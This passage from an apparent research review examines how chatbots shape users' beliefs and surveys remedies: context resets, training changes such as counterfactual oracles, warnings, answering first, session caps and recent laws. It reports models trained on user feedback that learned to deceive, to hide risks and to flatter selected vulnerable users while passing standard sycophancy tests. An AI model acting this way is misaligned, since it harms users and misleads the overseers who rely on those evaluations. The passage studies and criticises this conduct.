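| Temporary chat that neither reads nor saves memory | Cut | Cut | Cut | Open |
| History without the model's replies | Open | Open | Cut, unless the user repeated it | Open |
| Summary of the history | Partly cut | Open | Partly cut | Open |
| Memory divided by project | Open | Cut between projects | Open within the chat | Open |
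| Deletion of all chats and memories | Cut | Cut | Cut | Open |
| Narrow outputs | Open | Open | Reduced | Open, with less to retype |
| Fresh-context check | Cut for the reviewer | Cut if the reviewer has none | Cut if the user leaves it out | Open if the user writes the request |
| Conversation classifier | Open until someone acts | Open until someone acts | Open until someone acts | Open |

Context separation can block at most the first three paths. That may still help a lot, since the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest estimated effect in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm. A temporary chat starts without those messages, but users can bring their beliefs into it with their first message. For example, Brooks could have started a new one every morning by saying that he had broken modern encryption.

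Of the designs here, only a fresh-context check might give the reader a reason to stop retyping the idea. It would do this by changing her mind, so it is another form of influence. If the reviewer is wrong, the reader may give up a good idea, and this is especially likely when a theory is true but unusual.

### Tests of these designs on people

There appear to be no published trials that randomly assigned people to context resets, memory limits or fresh-context checks and then measured their beliefs. Shnaidman, Song and Jain's team all measured model outputs. Jain's team used real people's chats, but Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the team did not aim to test remedies.

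The closest experiments with people tested narrower output rather than separate contexts, and their results are mixed. Shorter and slower replies made the AI less persuasive in Hackenburg's political experiment, but shorter replies did not weaken Costello's dialogues about conspiracy theories.

Researchers could feasibly test separation by giving volunteers a chatbot for a month and randomly assigning them to one continuous conversation with memory, a clean chat each day, or a clean chat each day plus a neutral second opinion on any claim they were about to act on. The questions would need checkable answers so that researchers could distinguish corrected beliefs from those that had only weakened. Researchers could also count how often people in the clean chats typed in a claim that the chatbot had made on an earlier day. This would be the first direct measure of how much a chatbot's earlier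 output influences a new chat through what the user brings to it.

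## Training that gives the model no reward for changing the reader

Context resets and outside checks leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also change training so that it no longer rewards the model for agreeing with readers or altering what they think.

### How approval can reward influence

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, companies usually train it further on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some companies also use feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

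Whether a person approves of an answer depends on their state of mind as well as on the answer. Suppose Anna is unsure about Tom and would approve of a neutral first reply as often as one that confirms her guess. The confirming reply convinces her, though, which makes her more likely to approve of the advice that follows.

| First reply | Approval of first reply | Anna's belief afterwards | Approval of second reply | Expected approvals |
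|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom may be away | 50% | Unsure | 50% | 1.0 |
| Tom's annoyance is understandable | 50% | Convinced | 80% | 1.3 |

If training counts both ratings, it favours the confirming reply, even if nobody at the company intends to change Anna. The reply's whole advantage of 0.3 comes from the change in her.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model, on ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

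| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error that the user couldn't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
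| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the users already held the view the model supported, so the result was an extreme form of sycophancy. The advice setting is closer to the example of Anna. Its users were undecided, and the model changed what they did because the change led to better ratings later. Williams and colleagues admit this setting was unrealistic.

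In a repeat of the therapy experiment, only 2 percent of users were willing to reward harmful encouragement. The trained model identified those users from clues in their background descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show this behaviour. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

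Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved some test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how often commercial chatbots behave this way. Paid raters are probably harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

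### Training on real users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried a similar signal on real users. They trained a reward model to predict which replies users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

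The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them, though only from about 0.10 to 0.13 percent of replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the reward model had learned to favour farewells. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. The study shows that training can exploit real approval, but Han and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed users' beliefs.

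A more public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem, since Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi roughly a week later.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of work on a production chatbot, reports similar trouble with user ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and skipped it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scored such questions too low. The most useful reply to Anna might have been to ask how she knew that Tom was annoyed. The team stopped training directly on user signals and used them only as extra scores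 for ranking candidate answers.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Ranking candidates can still increase sycophancy, according to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They analysed what happens when a user holds a false belief and the model could either agree or correct it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

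new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time before training, the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting it, and β is 2. The weights are then 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for agreement and 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90 for correction, so the model agrees 54 percent of the time after training. Swapping the two rewards would instead lower agreement to about 14 percent.

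Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and picked the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

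Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 makes the two rewards equal and returns agreement to 30 percent. The penalty prevents training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. The researchers haven't trained a model with this exact penalty, but they cite an earlier study in which a similar one worked for selecting among candidate answers. The penalty also requires software that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

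### What the preference data contain

The reward models presumably learned to favour agreement from human ratings, but the evidence that people generally prefer it is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of such ratings and found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. As a share of all comparisons, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

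Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. It therefore seems to matter a great deal who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because training can amplify a preference that appears on only a minority of prompts. Even if raters approve of agreement only when a claim is true, a model might learn that agreement is rewarded in general. Bhattacharjee's team couldn't test this because it didn't train a model on the ratings. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the answer, as in any chat product with a thumbs-up button,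 but they haven't tested that either.

Companies can't rely on agreement among raters to find such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share it, in which case consistency checks would miss it.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small Llama model trained on instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of its answers, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes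 raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Better ratings or a penalty would reduce the reward for agreement. Another approach is to remove the reward for influence altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed one version for an "oracle", an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Like Chalmers, they worried that a very intelligent system might talk people into releasing it. The counterfactual oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, works like this:

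1. Someone asks a question whose answer software can check later, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
3. On the rare occasions when nobody reads it, software waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy.
4. On all other occasions the oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

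A suitable score for an unread answer is −(outcome − prediction)². The oracle scores highest by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and manipulating its readers does not raise its score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, investors and customers reacted to it:

profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast

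Suppose a company's profit would be 6 if nobody read a forecast of it, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if people did. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. Once people read this, the profit rises to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, but only because it had raised the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle's forecast still raises the profit by 1.8, but the oracle gets no reward for doing so.

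The original design needs occasions when people go without an answer. A question about a medical treatment, for example, is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The design also requires that people not put a question whose answer is hidden to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the occasions without an answer exist only in the model the system uses for planning.

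Most uses of a chatbot don't fit the counterfactual oracle's format. The oracle could forecast whether Tom will reply by Friday, but if it drafts an email that Anna never reads, there is no result to score.

### Ignoring reward that passes through the reader's mind

The second proposal lets people read every answer but changes how training counts the reward. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control.

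In a causal diagram of a chatbot, one chain of arrows might run from its answer to the state of the task, such as whether an email is finished, and then to the user's rating. Another runs from the answer to the user's beliefs and then to the rating. The state of the task and the user's beliefs can also affect each other. The chatbot can have an incentive to control those beliefs only if a chain leads from its answer through them to the reward.

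Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. When their method calculates the reward, it removes the arrows in the causal diagram that run from the answer and the task to the delicate beliefs. It assumes instead that the user has the beliefs she would have had after some default answer.

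If the neutral reply is the default in Anna's example, the calculation treats her as unsure at the second reply, whichever reply she received first. Both replies then score 1.0, so confirming her guess no longer has an advantage. But if she approved of the confirming reply 60 percent of the time in the first turn and the neutral one 50 percent, that difference of 0.1 would still favor the confirming reply. The method removes the reward for changing Anna's mind but not the reward for pleasing her as she is, so it would also need something like Shapira's penalty.

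Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a game where a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path and collects 1 point, but it still takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident.

They also simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating these preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

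### Influence without an incentive

The drifting preferences and the extra 1.8 in profit show that a system can change people without being rewarded for it. Chandra's simulated bot is a more worrying example, because it misled users with no goal for their beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the beliefs are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter many attempts to change those beliefs. Such stability is less plausible for someone who spends ten hours a day with one chatbot.

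Their method also requires an estimate of what the user believes and what she would have believed after a different answer. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, although it can be calculated in a simulation. For a real Anna, the company would need a detailed model of her mind, which would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her. The counterfactual oracle needs only a hidden answer and an outcome to check, so it doesn't require such a model.

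Both proposals make it hard to train a model to teach. If a tutor's reward came from a pupil's later test results, treating her beliefs about algebra as delicate would remove the reward for teaching her algebra. Scoring only lessons she doesn't read would remove it too, because an unread lesson can't improve her results. Developers could exempt algebra and protect her political views, or have an independent expert grade the explanation. But when someone asks whether to leave her marriage, the beliefs that need protecting are the ones she wants help with. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

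### What developers do now

Companies don't appear to use either proposal to train commercial chatbots. They mostly target sycophancy directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that training a model on artificial examples of disagreeing with mistaken users made it less sycophantic. Anthropic and OpenAI publish principles for their models' behaviour that discourage empty validation, and they report sycophancy results when they release models.

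Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 percent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic. Outside tests support Anthropic's claim better than Google's. Opus 4.5 did far better than Gemini 3 Pro in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, though they didn't test either model's predecessor.

Bhattacharjee's team at Meta ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 14 models from five companies, including Meta. Without personal context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. The messages were artificial and designed to invite agreement, so the rates don't apply to ordinary chats. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent from those who seemed open to it. Models may therefore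 be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

The range shows that very low rates are possible on this test, but not which training methods produced them. A low rate also doesn't rule out the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, which standard sycophancy tests often missed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which extends earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

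## Measures for the reader, and readers who do not want them

A chatbot can influence its readers even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. Readers can respond by discounting what they read, forming a view before they ask, or stopping for the night. These measures need no change to the model, and lawmakers have begun to require some of them. But they work only if the reader cooperates, and some readers don't want to.

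### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

The man whose autocomplete turned him against a driving charge was an invented example, but experiments have produced similar changes of opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

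Only 10 percent of people called the assistant's slanted suggestions unbalanced when the suggestions probably matched their own opinion, and 30 percent did when the suggestions contradicted it. Jakesch and colleagues didn't test whether a warning would help.

Several of the same researchers have since done so, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people took part in the first experiment, which was about standardised testing in schools. The biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't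 explain the shift.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance, then warned some about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion. News reports differ on what the warning contained. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the general disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that participants had learned that the AI would be, or had been, biased. If he is right, vague wording is a less likely explanation for why the warning failed.

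### Warnings about flattery and about persuasion

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own life. The model was instructed to treat the participant's conduct as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot only as AI. Others saw a banner that also warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and one version of this warning mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

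The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title claims slightly more than the data support. The fuller warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity. These drops weren't statistically significant, but a small benefit is still possible, because the data are compatible with drops of about 0.2, and the researchers had set the smallest effect of interest at 0.15. All participants also talked to the sycophantic version, so the experiment can't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

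Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do had a much larger effect in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). A chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 adults in the UK. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide this aim.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
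|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. In every group, 98 to 99 percent knew that they had talked to an AI. Those who read the instructions reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave it sooner.

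A warning about persuasion seemed to make little difference in Costello's dialogues about conspiracy theories, but that experiment was so small that it could have missed a halving of the persuasive effect. In the UK study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions immediately after one conversation, and they think the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. They want the notices to be binding and open to audit because an operator could publish a misleading one.

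### When a warning gives the reader something to use

Warnings seem to help most when readers can check the answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students played doctors who had to decide whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A supposed AI labelled 60 samples for them and was wrong ten times, always about the same type of sample. Students who had read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of the mislabelled samples, compared with 29 percent for students who had read nothing about its accuracy. The warned students did no worse on the samples the AI labelled correctly.

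The difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the misleading samples. After the AI was removed, the warned students made fewer errors (7 percent compared with 19), but this difference could have been due to chance. In a later experiment, a general warning offered some protection, but people with the warning and the AI still made more errors than people without the AI.

A student who doubts the AI can look at the cells again. Ibrahim's participants had no similar evidence to check, because the chatbot's only information about their quarrels came from them. Its tendency to agree with them was also harder to discount than a push for a particular policy would be, because they would have to doubt themselves. The informed user in the Bayesian model could do this because she knew exactly how the bot's replies were selected and never miscalculated.

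The autocomplete result fits this explanation less well. The suggestions always pushed in one direction, so warned writers could have discounted them. Perhaps the influence came partly from the writing itself, as people inferred their opinions from what they had written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

### Answering before the model does

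A reader can also settle on her own answer before seeing the model's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people from Spain, who read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their own rating before seeing the assessment of a supposed AI system, and the other half saw it first. The system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

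| Correct ratings | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement, both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The top row is weaker evidence for judging first than it appears, because the people who did so had not yet seen the wrong assessment. When they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 percent. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright, 32 stuck to the right answer or returned to it, and the other 32 must have settled on "medium". The bottom row has a similar problem, since it compares people who had seen correct advice with people who hadn't.

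Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's advice also become harder to help. *Who Goes First?* (Lungren, 2022), a radiology study, found that participants who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, although the extra step took no more time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but experts who did so made less use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgment.

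Even a reader who always answers first can pick up a model's bias over time, as participants did in the face-judging experiment by Glickman and Sharot. Each of the model's answers they saw could affect how they judged the next group of faces.

The order matters for writing too, with some qualifications. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that people who used a language model before thinking of their own supporting ideas ended up with ideas more like the model's. People who thought first felt more creatively capable and gave themselves more of the credit. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that late access to a model best preserved essay scores when people had enough time. When time was short, late access helped little, and access from the start helped more. Answering first is therefore a better habit when there is time to think, as with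 many family decisions, than when a deadline is close.

### An honest "I don't know" and a private note

Sometimes the right first answer is "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement and made them more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy partly restored their caution, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but saw less reason to. Anna had no good grounds for any explanation of Tom's silence, but a fluent reply about his annoyance made it easy for her to stop looking.

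It also matters whether the chatbot sees the reader's first answer. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, stating a guess didn't make participants independent, because the chatbot could then agree with it. Anna would do better to write "annoyed about the budget, or away?" on a piece of paper and ask the chatbot a question that mentions neither possibility. Naaman told Science News that he similarly writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

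No trial appears to have compared a private commitment with one typed into the chat. The experiment would be easy to run, and its result could be quite different from those of the courtroom and radiology studies, in which the AI's assessment did not depend on the person's answer.

### Breaks and session caps

Microsoft introduced an early cap in February 2023, days after it opened its Bing chatbot to testers. In long conversations the chatbot had produced strange and hostile replies and declared its love for a New York Times journalist. Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn was a question and its reply. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation with an empty context window. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most people found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations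 had 50 or more messages. It began to relax the limits within days.

The cap on conversation length makes sense as a remedy for the model's behaviour, since it would prevent transcripts like the 116-turn conversation about a simulated world. But a user could still start the next conversation with the conclusion of the last.

A break affects the reader more directly, because beliefs can fade during it and the reader can hear from other people. Suppose the naive user in Chandra's simulation has received twelve more worrying replies than reassuring ones, so she is over 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. If a night's sleep halved that surplus, she would wake up 92 percent sure, and six more worrying replies would make her as sure as before. The break would help her much more if she spent part of it talking to a doctor.

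Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wants chatbots to offer more natural ways out of a conversation. In *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, she told Straight Arrow News that products could let people pause and give them more chances to stop, instead of ending each reply with an offer of further help, as many now do. This seems sensible, since an unobtrusive ending is less annoying than a pop-up. But no published trial seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to break reminders, session caps or easier exits and then measured their beliefs.

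### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also, by default, show a reminder at least every three hours that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and lets injured users sue.

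New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice at the start need not appear more than once a day. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, but they don't have to suggest that users take a break.

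Neither New York's law nor California's limits how long anyone may chat, sets a general rule against encouraging dependence, or requires a warning about sycophancy. In New York, a user who spent ten hours a day with a companion bot, as Allan Brooks did with ChatGPT, would see about three reminders after the initial notice, while an adult in California might see none.

China has gone further, with rules on human-like interactive services that took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent. The draft also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to make it easy to leave services that offer emotional companionship, and it let guardians limit a child's time. The final text may differ in detail.

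Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to test the reasoning behind this rule, and it made no meaningful difference to persuasion. The plain AI banner in Ibrahim's experiment didn't help either. These notices may still serve other purposes, such as preventing fraud, and they might matter to a lonely user who has begun to think of the chatbot as a person. But there is little evidence that they limit influence on people who already know they are talking to an AI.

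None of these laws seems to have a published evaluation of its effect on users' beliefs or dependence. The laws are recent, but a company that already shows a reminder every three hours could learn a lot about the reminders' effects by varying the interval at random.

### Users who want protection and users who don't

Cheng and Song (2026) end *When the Loop Closes*, their case report on the "second brain", by separating two aims that they think discussions of AI safety often confuse. One is to protect people who don't want to lose control of their own thinking. Designers can help these people by separating conversations, limiting the size of the context window and prompting users to consult someone outside, and designers bear most of the responsibility if the design fails.

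The other aim is to stop people who knowingly push the boundary. Cheng and Song believe no design can do this, because such people can rebuild the system, get around its limits or switch to another product. Tighter restrictions would mainly take useful features away from everyone else. Cheng and Song place most of the responsibility in these cases on the user, who has made an informed choice.

Design measures can still help some users, even if a determined user can get around them. Someone who is only half determined may go to bed if continuing takes effort. But people also leave products that restrict them. Straight Arrow News cites reporting by 404 Media that safety changes at Character.AI, a companion-bot company, had made its bots less compelling and that users were leaving. It also cites reporting on a growing number of small chatbot platforms with fewer safeguards. These accounts don't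 show how many of the departing users moved to something riskier and how many stopped altogether.

Users are hard to sort into these two groups. During a single episode, the participant in the case report described the process as a conscious choice and also wrote that "this is a help request". Cheng and Song don't see a contradiction, since they think a person can understand a loop accurately and still be unable to act on that understanding. But a designer who received both messages would have to decide which one to act on. Cheng and Song also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because the person who assigns responsibility to the user is that same user. They ask for further cases in which the researcher has no such stake.

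### The case for adult choice

Adults can spend every evening on chess, prayer or an online game without having to show anyone that it is good for them. They can also adopt odd beliefs and keep unhelpful friends. If a woman knows that her companion bot flatters her and enjoys it anyway, a company that cuts her off puts its judgement about her life ahead of hers. She may have few other sources of comfort, and the company will not replace the one it takes away.

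Restrictions also affect people who don't need them. A company can't easily tell an absorbed novelist from a deluded user, and the earlier example of a conversation classifier suggests that most of its flags would be false alarms. To find the deluded users, the company would have to monitor everyone's private conversations.

This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way to children, which is one reason California requires break reminders only for minors. It is also weaker when the user doesn't know what she is choosing. Someone who believes her chatbot judges her quarrels impartially hasn't agreed to flattery, even if she uses it every day.

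### How the loop can produce the consent

People seem to like sycophantic answers, partly because they mistake them for impartial or honest ones. Myra Cheng (not the Cheng of the case report) led the main study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). According to Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who used the study's sycophantic AI became less willing to repair a conflict, yet trusted the AI more and rated its quality higher. The Transmitter adds that participants were more likely to return to sycophantic models and often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest".

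Ratings of real conversations support this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for chats that could weaken users' hold on reality, or lead them to adopt judgements or take actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users approved of chats more often when the potential for such harm was higher.

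However, approval was lower than usual when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values or judgement. The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs; they still rated their chats well. We would expect this if people can notice an action they regret but can't easily notice that they are wrong. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, so they may not represent everyone.

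These findings support an argument against taking a user's consent at face value. The woman whose companion bot took her side against her sister may reject any limit on the bot, but the bot helped to shape that judgement. If the company counts her continued use as approval of the bot's influence, it is relying on approval that the influence helped to produce.

But the argument needs a limit, or it would rule out every experience that changes people. A music teacher shapes the taste by which a pupil later judges the lessons, and a good marriage changes what both people want. By the standard of what a reader would accept on reflection, the woman's approval would count for more if she had read through the year's conversations, knew that the bot would have sided with her whatever she had done, and had spent a month without it. Even this test may not settle a case, because the participant in the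 case report kept going back to System A after explaining what had happened.

The evidence also doesn't establish how often a loop produces consent. A preference measured after one conversation shows that people enjoy agreement, but they probably enjoyed it before chatbots existed. To test the argument, researchers would have to ask people which limits they wanted before they began using a companion bot, ask again after some months, and compare their answers with those of people who had used a less agreeable bot or none.

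### Limits chosen in advance

If the later consent is suspect, a product could rely on limits the woman set before she started, such as an hour a day or no advice about seeing her sister. The company would then be enforcing her own decision, which answers much of the objection that it is overriding an adult's choice. Gamblers make a similar arrangement when they ask a casino to bar them for a year.

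It is difficult to decide how she should be able to lift the limit. If she can do it with one click, the limit will fail on the evenings when she most needs it, but if she can never do it, she is stuck with a decision that may have been mistaken, or that no longer makes sense because her sister has become violent. A reasonable compromise is a delay, so that a stricter limit could take effect at once and a looser one after three days. She could also name a friend who has to agree, provided the friend hasn't learned about the quarrels only from screenshots of the chat.

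A delay gives a passing mood time to fade, but not a belief that has grown over a year. A reader may wait three days and still want the limit gone. The original dilemma then returns in a milder form, since she has had some time to reconsider. A company's limit also applies only to its own product, so she can open another chatbot in the meantime.

Many people would never set a limit, because few expect to need one when they first ask a chatbot about pi or a slow colleague. A default limit would cover them, but the company or a legislature would have to choose it. A default that users could change after a short delay would interfere less than a fixed cap with people who want long conversations, though someone else would still have made the initial choice for them.

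Advance limits would do least for people who want the loop from the start. The participant in the case report designed System A to take over some of their own reflection, so on the first day they would have recorded a preference for more influence. System B's rule about deleting conversations came closer to an advance limit, but the participant had written it and could remove it at any time.
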